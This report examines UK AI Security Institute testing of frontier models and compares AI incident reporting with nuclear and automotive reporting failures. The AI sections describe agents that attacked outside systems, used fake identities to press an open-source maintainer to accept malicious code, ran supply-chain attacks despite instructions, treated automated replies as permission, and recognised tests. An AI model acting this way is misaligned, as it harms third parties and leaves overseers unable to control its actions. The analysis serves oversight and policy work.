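The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled staff but no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and signs of misalignment, but no UK law requires a developer to give it a model, answer its questions or tell it when something has gone wrong. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, has a right to receive reports but little evident capacity to interpret them.

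### Staff, money and access

AISI recruited quickly. In a May 2024 progress report, it said it had more than 30 technical researchers, close to the 36 people in the EU AI Office's whole evaluation unit two years later. AISI has since published work on biology, cyberattacks, persuasion and the monitoring of AI agents, so its team is presumably much larger now.

Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The latest UK Budget added £500 million to cover frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so that figure is a poor guide to how many testers AISI can hire.

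Country News reports that AISI gets its access to models through voluntary agreements with the major developers. It has continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing for high-risk capabilities. Under these arrangements, developers have supplied models before release and let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Some have also let AISI staff attack the internal monitors that the developers use to watch their own models. The EU's rules don't give officials this kind of access routinely, although the Commission could demand some of it.

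A developer can refuse to give AISI the access it needs for testing. It could withhold a model, leave the filters on, or supply the model too close to release for a proper test. AISI could complain publicly, but it has no legal remedy. Open-weight models are the only exception, because anyone can download the published weights and run them. AISI has tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

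### How AISI tests a model

AISI and the developer first agree which version of the model AISI will test and which safeguards will stay on. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do, while testing with them measures what a user could get the public product to do.

The testers then choose tasks. For hacking, AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Narrow tasks are quicker to run and easier to compare, but a model that solves each one separately may still fail to combine them into an attack.

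Next, they try to bring out the model's full ability by giving it suitable tools and enough computing power. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A tester can make a model look less capable by stopping it early, so an official comparing two results needs to know how much computing power each model had.

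A model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next, so testers repeat the runs. They then examine the transcripts to confirm that the model solved the task as intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff combine automated scans with manual review and have published their own software for following an agent's work through a long transcript.

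AISI shares its findings with three audiences. It tells the developer about weaknesses so the company can fix them. It briefs ministers, including in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published on 30 November. It gives the public individual test results and periodic surveys, and some findings also appear in developers' system cards. The first survey came out in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as an aid to decision-makers that makes no policy recommendations. The survey found that AI models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, an industry-wide trend that a single company's system card could not show.

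### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about 3 of 10 attempts.

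The April result showed that such an attack was possible, as even one success would have. But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The apparent doubling in May is also weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes were distributed at random across the twenty attempts, they would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time.

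Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview as strikingly good at computer security. AISI's testing supported that claim and showed that the model's main advantage was in linking many steps together. On individual tasks, it was not far ahead of other recent frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, which suggested that the advance was not confined to one company. Anthropic could not have established this by testing only its own model.

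The range had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so AISI did not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

### The 122 runs of July

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a real maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

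| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By these figures, the rate was about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The comparison between the two companies' models is therefore much less certain than it appears in the table.

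The government's own test caused this incident. AISI had given the agents open internet access without telling them how they were allowed to use it, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. Staff learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. A monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked could have stopped them sooner, but AISI did not have one.

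| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The evaluation and the unsanctioned activity begin |
| 28 July | AISI detects the activity and stops the runs |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |
| 1 October | AISI publishes an update on the security of its evaluations |
| 23 October | AISI publishes a study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack |

Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to alert the users the agent had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, although the two had not yet agreed on the scope. None of the laws covered in earlier sections clearly required AISI to report, because they place the duty on developers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, any deadline for OpenAI would have started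 only on 3 August, when OpenAI learned that its model was involved, six days after AISI did.

OpenAI (2026) gave the same count of actions and added that AISI's instructions had named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. The instructions gave no guidance on using the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that a private testing firm, Irregular, had separately reported an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website after a configuration mistake. Anthropic's model was responsible for most of the activity in AISI's test, but Anthropic left the case out of its assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents and said it planned to examine the transcripts later. AISI's account was therefore the main public source on Mythos 5's role in the case.

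AISI replied to the obvious criticism partly by pointing out that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in frontier testing, but it accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider this practice as models improved. It promised real-time monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that the agents can solve each task as intended. It was already using tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so these runs were an exception.

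### GPT-6 Astra in September

AISI's next major finding came from a simulation that put no real systems at risk. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off and looked for attacks on software outside the scope of the task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed an occasional attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

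OpenAI's own tests seemed to show the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI left the independent findings out of the announcement but described them in the system card. An official who read only the announcement would have concluded that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits.

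Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests used different tasks. A model might respect a simple boundary in one setting but cross a less familiar one in another. AISI's figure also reflects both skill and willingness, since a less capable model could attempt an attack and fail to complete it. To separate the two, an official would need to know how often each model attempted an attack.

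Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, so its attack rate under close supervision could be lower than 29.2%.

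AISI said information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing how models behave. A report of one event can give testers a scenario to run many times on several models, which shows whether the behaviour was a fluke. But AISI said that finding kinds of failure no earlier model had shown was an urgent and open problem.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results can be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model would attack an outside system in 20% of real tasks but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects three tests in four, the testers will see an attack in only 5% of runs, and running the test thousands of times will not correct the underestimate.

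The error can also go the other way. An agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise may do things it would avoid if it knew they were real. AISI could not establish when the agents in July understood that their actions had real effects, and called the evidence mixed. It named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of the September tests. A rate measured in a simulation could therefore be too high or too low, and more runs would not show which.

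Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, its staff put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to remove identifying clues. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

AISI has tried to make its scenarios more realistic. It tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. The models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, according to Nexairi Mentis, which makes the result more convincing. But two Claude models often refused to take part in the research, so AISI could learn less about whether they would sabotage it.

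### Safeguards, time and results that go out of date

AISI switches off safeguards to find out what a model could do if someone got around them. The results are also relevant to a developer's internal use, where the public product's filters may not apply. But because the safeguards are off, AISI's headline figures do not describe what an ordinary customer would experience. After AISI's newest result, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter protections.

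That result, published on 1 December, came from Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

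The range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, so the result does not show that the models could get past a competent team. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, the second time in five months that a setup mistake had affected agents' behaviour in an AISI test. AISI disclosed both mistakes itself. Officials who rely on government tests need such disclosures as much as those who rely on company tests. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, because it did not try every way of improving their performance.

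Results like these become outdated quickly. In December 2025, the government reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Models saturate ranges as they do other tests, so AISI has to keep building harder ones. Once a single run takes a day or two, AISI also has more difficulty making many attempts, trying a second setup and reading the transcripts carefully before a release.

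Some dangerous behaviour may not appear in that time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using its agents more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The paper concludes that testing before release remains necessary but that control must depend more on monitoring and incident handling afterwards. AISI has no right to see either, because a developer that agrees to let it test a model is not thereby obliged to report what the model does later.

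### The UK's position in late 2026

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that governments should agree on four "guardrails" for AI. Under these guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must benefit the public. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in November 2027. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him that day, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a parliamentary report on AI safety two weeks earlier contained many of the same principles.

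For now, the government is asking companies to cooperate. Burnham offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but he announced no legal duty to submit models for testing or to report incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres, managed IT providers and essential services such as energy and health to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help officials learn about attacks on those organisations, but the bill would not create a general duty for AI developers to report what their models do.

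### Whether AISI should have legal powers

The main reason to give AISI legal powers is that a company can refuse access when testing matters most. A developer with a worrying result, or one racing a competitor to release a model, has more reason than usual to keep outsiders away. Voluntary testing also means that only companies that cooperate risk embarrassing findings. Some developers may accept a legal requirement. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his proposed principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

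A duty to report incidents would also improve AISI's tests. Its staff can recreate an incident only if they know about it. OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki for weeks before anyone outside the company understood what the agents were doing. If AISI had received their logs in June, it could have checked whether other companies' models behaved the same way.

However, companies currently let AISI switch off their filters and attack their monitors, which requires a lot of trust and help from their engineers. If the same staff could recommend a fine, a company might give them only what the law required. The UK also has limited leverage over developers based mainly in the United States. They could release a model later in Britain, or not at all, although losing a large market would be costly.

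AISI can also influence decisions without legal powers. When it published the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, urged organisations to reassess their resilience and disconnect systems that did not need internet access. It also advised them to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* that Burnham had received the findings before he appeared in parliament. But these responses were directed at potential victims or at policy in general. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published, and AISI had no power to delay the release.

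Parliament could require incident reports without turning AISI into a regulator. Another body could enforce the duty and issue penalties, while AISI's specialists used the reports to design tests. This would partly separate testing from punishment, although companies would still know that the two bodies shared information. Parliament could also create a power to demand access, for use only against developers that refuse to cooperate, so that the existing agreements would continue wherever they worked.

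Any such law should cover the testers too. AISI disclosed the July incident promptly, but it decided for itself whom to tell and when. If the state can require companies to hand over models with their safeguards off, the bodies that run those models should also have to report when an agent acts outside its permitted limits, and someone other than AISI should investigate what went wrong.

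## Earlier reporting systems in nuclear power and cars

Duties to report AI incidents are too new to show how well they work in the long run. Nuclear plant operators and carmakers have had similar duties for much longer, and in three cases investigators later established what the company had reported and what the regulator did with the information. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio, and 18 months later the same kind of failure wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The US road safety regulator received reports about a faulty General Motors ignition switch for more than a decade without recognising the fault. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise reported a crash but omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

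### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor system as steam. No gauge showed how much water was left around the fuel, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. Its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system was too full and turned off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. After about 20 minutes, they realised the relief valve was open and shut a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel survived.

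On 28 March 1979, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor was close to full power, and the operators took more than two hours to close the backup valve. Part of the core melted. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on people's physical health. It estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion, even if the plant could run again. The commission said the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

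The plant's owner reported the Davis-Besse event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and both the NRC and the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, looked into it. In November 1977 an engineer at the supplier proposed clearer instructions for operators, but a colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 a more senior engineer warned that the same mistake under other circumstances could cause a very serious accident, and urged the company to tell its customers when to leave the pumps on. Staff who dealt with those customers worried that following the new instructions might overfill and damage the system. In August they asked another manager to settle the question, but nobody had done so by the following March, 13 months after the senior engineer's warning.

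The commission, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, called this a lack of "closure". People raised important safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not resolve them or tell those who most needed to know. No one was responsible for making sure that an answer reached the control rooms, so each person in the chain at Babcock & Wilcox could reasonably think that someone else was dealing with the question.

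The supplier also failed to tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors before Three Mile Island. An operator in Pennsylvania therefore had no way to learn from what had happened in Ohio, even though the regulator and the supplier both knew about it.

The NRC failed mainly in reading the reports it received. The Kemeny Commission found that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. When a problem affected several plants, NRC staff labelled it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without resolving it. The label made these problems easier to put off, although they should have been more urgent than a problem at a single reactor.

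Officials and engineers also had a fixed idea of what a serious accident would look like. They had thoroughly studied the break of a large pipe, which leaves operators no time to intervene, and assumed that if a plant could survive that, they did not need to worry about smaller failures. An event in which a small valve stuck and operators misread a gauge did not match this idea. There was also no evidence that nuclear plants had hurt a member of the public in years of operation, and the Kemeny Commission thought this had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction.

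The NRC learned of the near miss at Davis-Besse because its rules required plants to report equipment failures as well as harm to people. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports mainly when harm occurs, so officials might never learn of an equivalent event at an AI developer. But the NRC's broader rules were not enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, because nobody at the agency had the job of working out what the Davis-Besse event meant for other plants.

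### The office and the institute

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data. Its staff, who did not license or inspect plants, read reports from all of them and looked for patterns that an inspector at a single plant would miss. The first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had warned before the Three Mile Island accident that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. From 1984 the NRC also required fuller reports on significant events, including the cause, the possible consequences, the corrective action and any similar earlier events at the plant, which meant the company had to search its own records for a pattern before the regulator did.

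The nuclear companies founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. It analyses events at member plants, shares the lessons with the others, and sends teams of experienced engineers to check whether managers have acted on them. It keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Most also sold electricity in separate areas, so they had little reason to hide safety lessons from each other.

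These repairs addressed the right problem but did not solve it permanently. The NRC abolished the office in 1999 and divided its work among other departments. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the industry and the plant had all failed to follow up on earlier leaks of this kind. The plant's operator later admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC, so this time the reporting had failed as well as the follow-up. Closing the office may have contributed, but warnings about boric acid went back to the 1980s, when the office was still open. The NRC afterwards rebuilt a central programme for reviewing operating experience.

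### What the regulator knew about GM's ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths by June 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had looked at the airbag failures in 2007 and decided not to investigate.

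*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examines the information NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation received about GM cars with faulty ignition switches. Between 2003 and the recall, GM sent the office about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected models. The office also had 9,266 consumer complaints about these cars. Many of these documents concerned other problems, but several clearly described the faulty switch.

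| Date | Information that reached the regulator | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver says the engine cut out three times when a knee hit the keys | Contractors file it under "unknown or other" and headlight switches |
| March 2005 | A GM employee finds that a light knock to the key can stall a Chevrolet Cobalt | GM codes it as an engine problem |
| April 2007 | NHTSA's own crash investigators name the switch position as a possible cause of an airbag failure | The defects office does not review their report |
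| June 2007 | GM forwards a Wisconsin state trooper's report on the same crash, which also links the switch to the airbags | Two staff review it and do not note the link |
| November 2007 | A screener's proposal to investigate airbag failures cites 4 deaths and 29 crashes | A panel declines and does not record why |
| February 2010 | Two staff review an investigation of another fatal Cobalt crash | Neither reports the findings |
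| 2012–2013 | GM files 13 field reports on airbags that may relate to the switch | Staff read one before the recall |

The trooper had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalt switches turning off. He could make the connection because he started from one crash and asked what might explain it. NHTSA had organised its data and staff by component. An engine specialist who reviewed the second crash in 2010 told the auditors that he would have noted only problems in his own area, which did not include airbags.

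The staff who handled airbags did not know enough about them. Three screeners assigned to airbags had no training in them, and one had originally joined to work on child seats. In 2007 the panel believed that the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. It did not consider that the key might have cut the power. The office's airbag investigator argued against opening a case because the Cobalt's complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

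The investigator's comparison was reasonable, but its result depended heavily on which figures he used. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. A high rank doesn't prove that a car has a defect. To interpret the ranks, the office needed a model of what the figures would look like without a defect, which it did not consistently have. The staff who interpreted its statistical tests told the auditors they had no background in statistics.

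Most of the unread field reports from 2012 and 2013 went unread because GM had started sending documents in a newer Microsoft Word format, which the office's software could not process. Nobody noticed until after the recall. Checking whether GM reported on time would not have revealed the problem, because the reports had arrived.

### How 13 people screened the evidence

NHTSA had 13 staff working on the stage before an investigation, including four who handled manufacturers' data. One employee did the first check of every consumer complaint, about 330 each working day in 2014. He spent roughly half his time on other duties. If he had four hours a day for complaints, he could give each one about 44 seconds. He passed about 10% to eight screeners who were more specialised and set the rest aside. For the cars in the GM recall, he passed on 27 of the last 926 complaints, or 3%.

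The shortage of staff explains a good deal, but a larger staff with the same habits could still have missed the switch. Two of the office's staff, one of them an airbag investigator, had the trooper's report in 2007. After the panel turned down the proposal that November, the office assigned one screener to watch for further airbag failures. A senior official had urged the office to learn as much as it could quickly because of the deaths, but when the screener left in 2008, nobody took over. As with Babcock & Wilcox's memos, no one was left responsible for following up on the warning.

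The office was also reluctant to start investigations that might not lead to a recall. About 70% of those it opened in 2011 and 2012 did, and one division chief told the auditors that too many investigations without a recall could damage NHTSA's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned which proposals their managers would reject and stopped making them. A recall rate that high can mean that the regulator is investigating only the obvious cases.

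### What GM and other carmakers left out

GM did withhold information from NHTSA. In a review released in June 2015, NHTSA repeated its charge that the company had hidden facts needed to assess the problem, but also faulted itself for failing to understand important technology (IndustryWeek, *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*, 2015). That September, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. A GM engineer had also approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so anyone comparing older and newer cars could not tell from the number that the switches were different.

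The auditors did not assess whether GM had fully disclosed what it knew, but their findings show that the concealment cannot explain the whole delay. By the spring of 2012, NHTSA had held the trooper's report for almost five years. A fuller report from GM would probably have led to an earlier recall, because NHTSA would not have had to connect the evidence itself. But NHTSA already had enough evidence to start asking about the switch.

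NHTSA's weak review of the reports also made it easier for companies to report badly. The agency gave manufacturers 24 broad codes for vehicles that could have more than 15,000 components, and when a company asked which code to use, staff left the choice to the company. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so to check these reports. Its requests for the documents behind the summary figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four in 2010–2014. Staff said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

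One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA. Two NHTSA employees asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company disclosed the omission in October 2014. Another company had failed to report for about ten years, and NHTSA had known since 2004. The companies may have been careless rather than dishonest, but regular checks would have found the problem sooner either way.

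NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It began bringing crash investigators into the meetings that decide whether to open a case, and told staff to consider whether a failure in one part of a car could cause a symptom in another. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) also appointed a team of three outside experts. Gardner Web's *NHTSA Promises Recall Process Overhaul* reports that the agency's second internal review called for 380 new employees and another $90 million. That would have greatly expanded an office that, according to Autoblog (2015), had 51 staff and $10 million a year.

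Training changed more slowly. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) followed up on recommendations it had first made in 2011 and found that the defects office had written a training plan but not carried it out. That office's staff might therefore still have lacked the skills to identify defects more than four years after the auditors raised the problem and two years after the recall.

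### Cruise's crash report

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. They had to report the most serious within a day and send an update ten days later. The order is the closest of the three cases to AI incident reporting because it depended on developers being candid about their own software.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Any driver in the Cruise car's position would have found it hard to avoid hitting her, but the dragging was a software failure that could happen again.

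Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but did not mention the dragging, and neither did its update ten days later. Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when the company filed the first report. They had a video of it, which they planned to show to officials in meetings on 3 October without explaining what it showed. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems interfered with the video in some of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not point out what the officials might have missed.

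California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the department the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the cars' safety.

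| Authority | Action | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty for withholding information, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order over incomplete crash reports, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | Criminal fine for a false report intended to influence an investigation, November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company spending well over a billion dollars a year. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped its driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars to change the software, and lost its chief executive. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, for reasons that included the crash, the cost, and growing competition.

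This was a failure to report, and even a skilled reader could not have found the dragging in a report that didn't mention it, though an official might have asked what the car did after it stopped. The omission was discovered because a video provided a second record and because two agencies talked to each other. Officials who receive an AI incident report will often lack a second record, because the logs usually stay with the developer.

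NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to submit a plan to improve its compliance and to report in more detail on its operations for at least two years. In 2025 the agency loosened the rules for the whole industry, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The extra time lets companies write more complete first reports, but the fact missing from Cruise's report was available on the first day.

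### Which features could carry over

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and railways. The car industry is not one of the nine, but the paper uses the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as an example of the effects of vague definitions. The paper describes each system by seven features: its goal, who reports and receives reports, the type of incident, how far a danger must develop before it is reported, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

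A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. It can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because someone who expects a fine will be reluctant to volunteer a mistake. The nuclear industry divided these aims between the NRC, which can punish companies, and the industry's own institute, which advises them confidentially. NHTSA's defects office tried to learn about failures from companies that faced an expensive recall if it found a defect.

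NASA runs the best-known system for learning from incident reports, which covers aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish them. When the railway regulator copied this design, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew. So confidentiality and an independent host are not enough to attract companies that see little benefit in joining.

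AI developers may be more like the railways. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and lack the labour unions that help run some other aviation reporting programmes. The nuclear institute also depended on companies that would all suffer if one had an accident. AI companies share some of that risk, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all, but a developer might also gain customers from a competitor's failure.

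Compulsory reporting is therefore more promising for serious events, and there is some evidence that it changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a further improvement. No such benefit has yet been measured for AI reporting, and it would be harder to measure for the worst AI harms because, unlike identity theft, they have not happened.

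Near-miss reporting is the most valuable feature to copy, but it can easily produce more reports than a regulator can read. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A regulator that received only the reports of major harm would have missed nearly all the evidence, but with a staff like NHTSA's, it would have had to leave most reports unread if it had received them all. Wei and Heim suggest that local or specialised systems filter reports and pass on only what others can learn from, as the international system for nuclear plants does.

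The design of the form also matters. GM's field reports on one faulty switch ended up under "engine" and "electrical" because reporters had to choose a code for the kind of problem, whether or not they knew what it was. A sample form in the paper by Sidhu and colleagues has tick boxes for a system's intended use, but also fields for the exact model version, the system's level of autonomy, the tools it could reach, its interactions with other systems and possible contributing factors. Officials could then group incidents by several characteristics, so a company's first guess at the cause would not determine who read the report.

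Someone still has to compare the incidents that different developers report. The closest equivalent to the NRC's operating-experience office would be a small team that does this and follows up on each warning until the developers have acted. It would have no part in approving models or fining developers. New York's dedicated AI office could include such a team. The team would need the right to send lessons to other companies without naming the source, because the Davis-Besse report couldn't help the operators of Three Mile Island while it stayed in the files of the regulator and the supplier.

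### Where the comparison breaks down

Cars and reactors change slowly. A Cobalt built in 2005 was still on the road in 2014, so a recall could fix the car that had caused the complaints. A frontier developer may replace a model within months, so the model in a report may be out of use by the time an investigation ends. Incidents may also follow each other more quickly. Thirteen months passed between the warning at Babcock & Wilcox and the accident, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks after others had stopped using DseWiki. An AI regulator would have to read reports much faster than the NRC did, and direct its advice at models that didn't exist when the incident happened.

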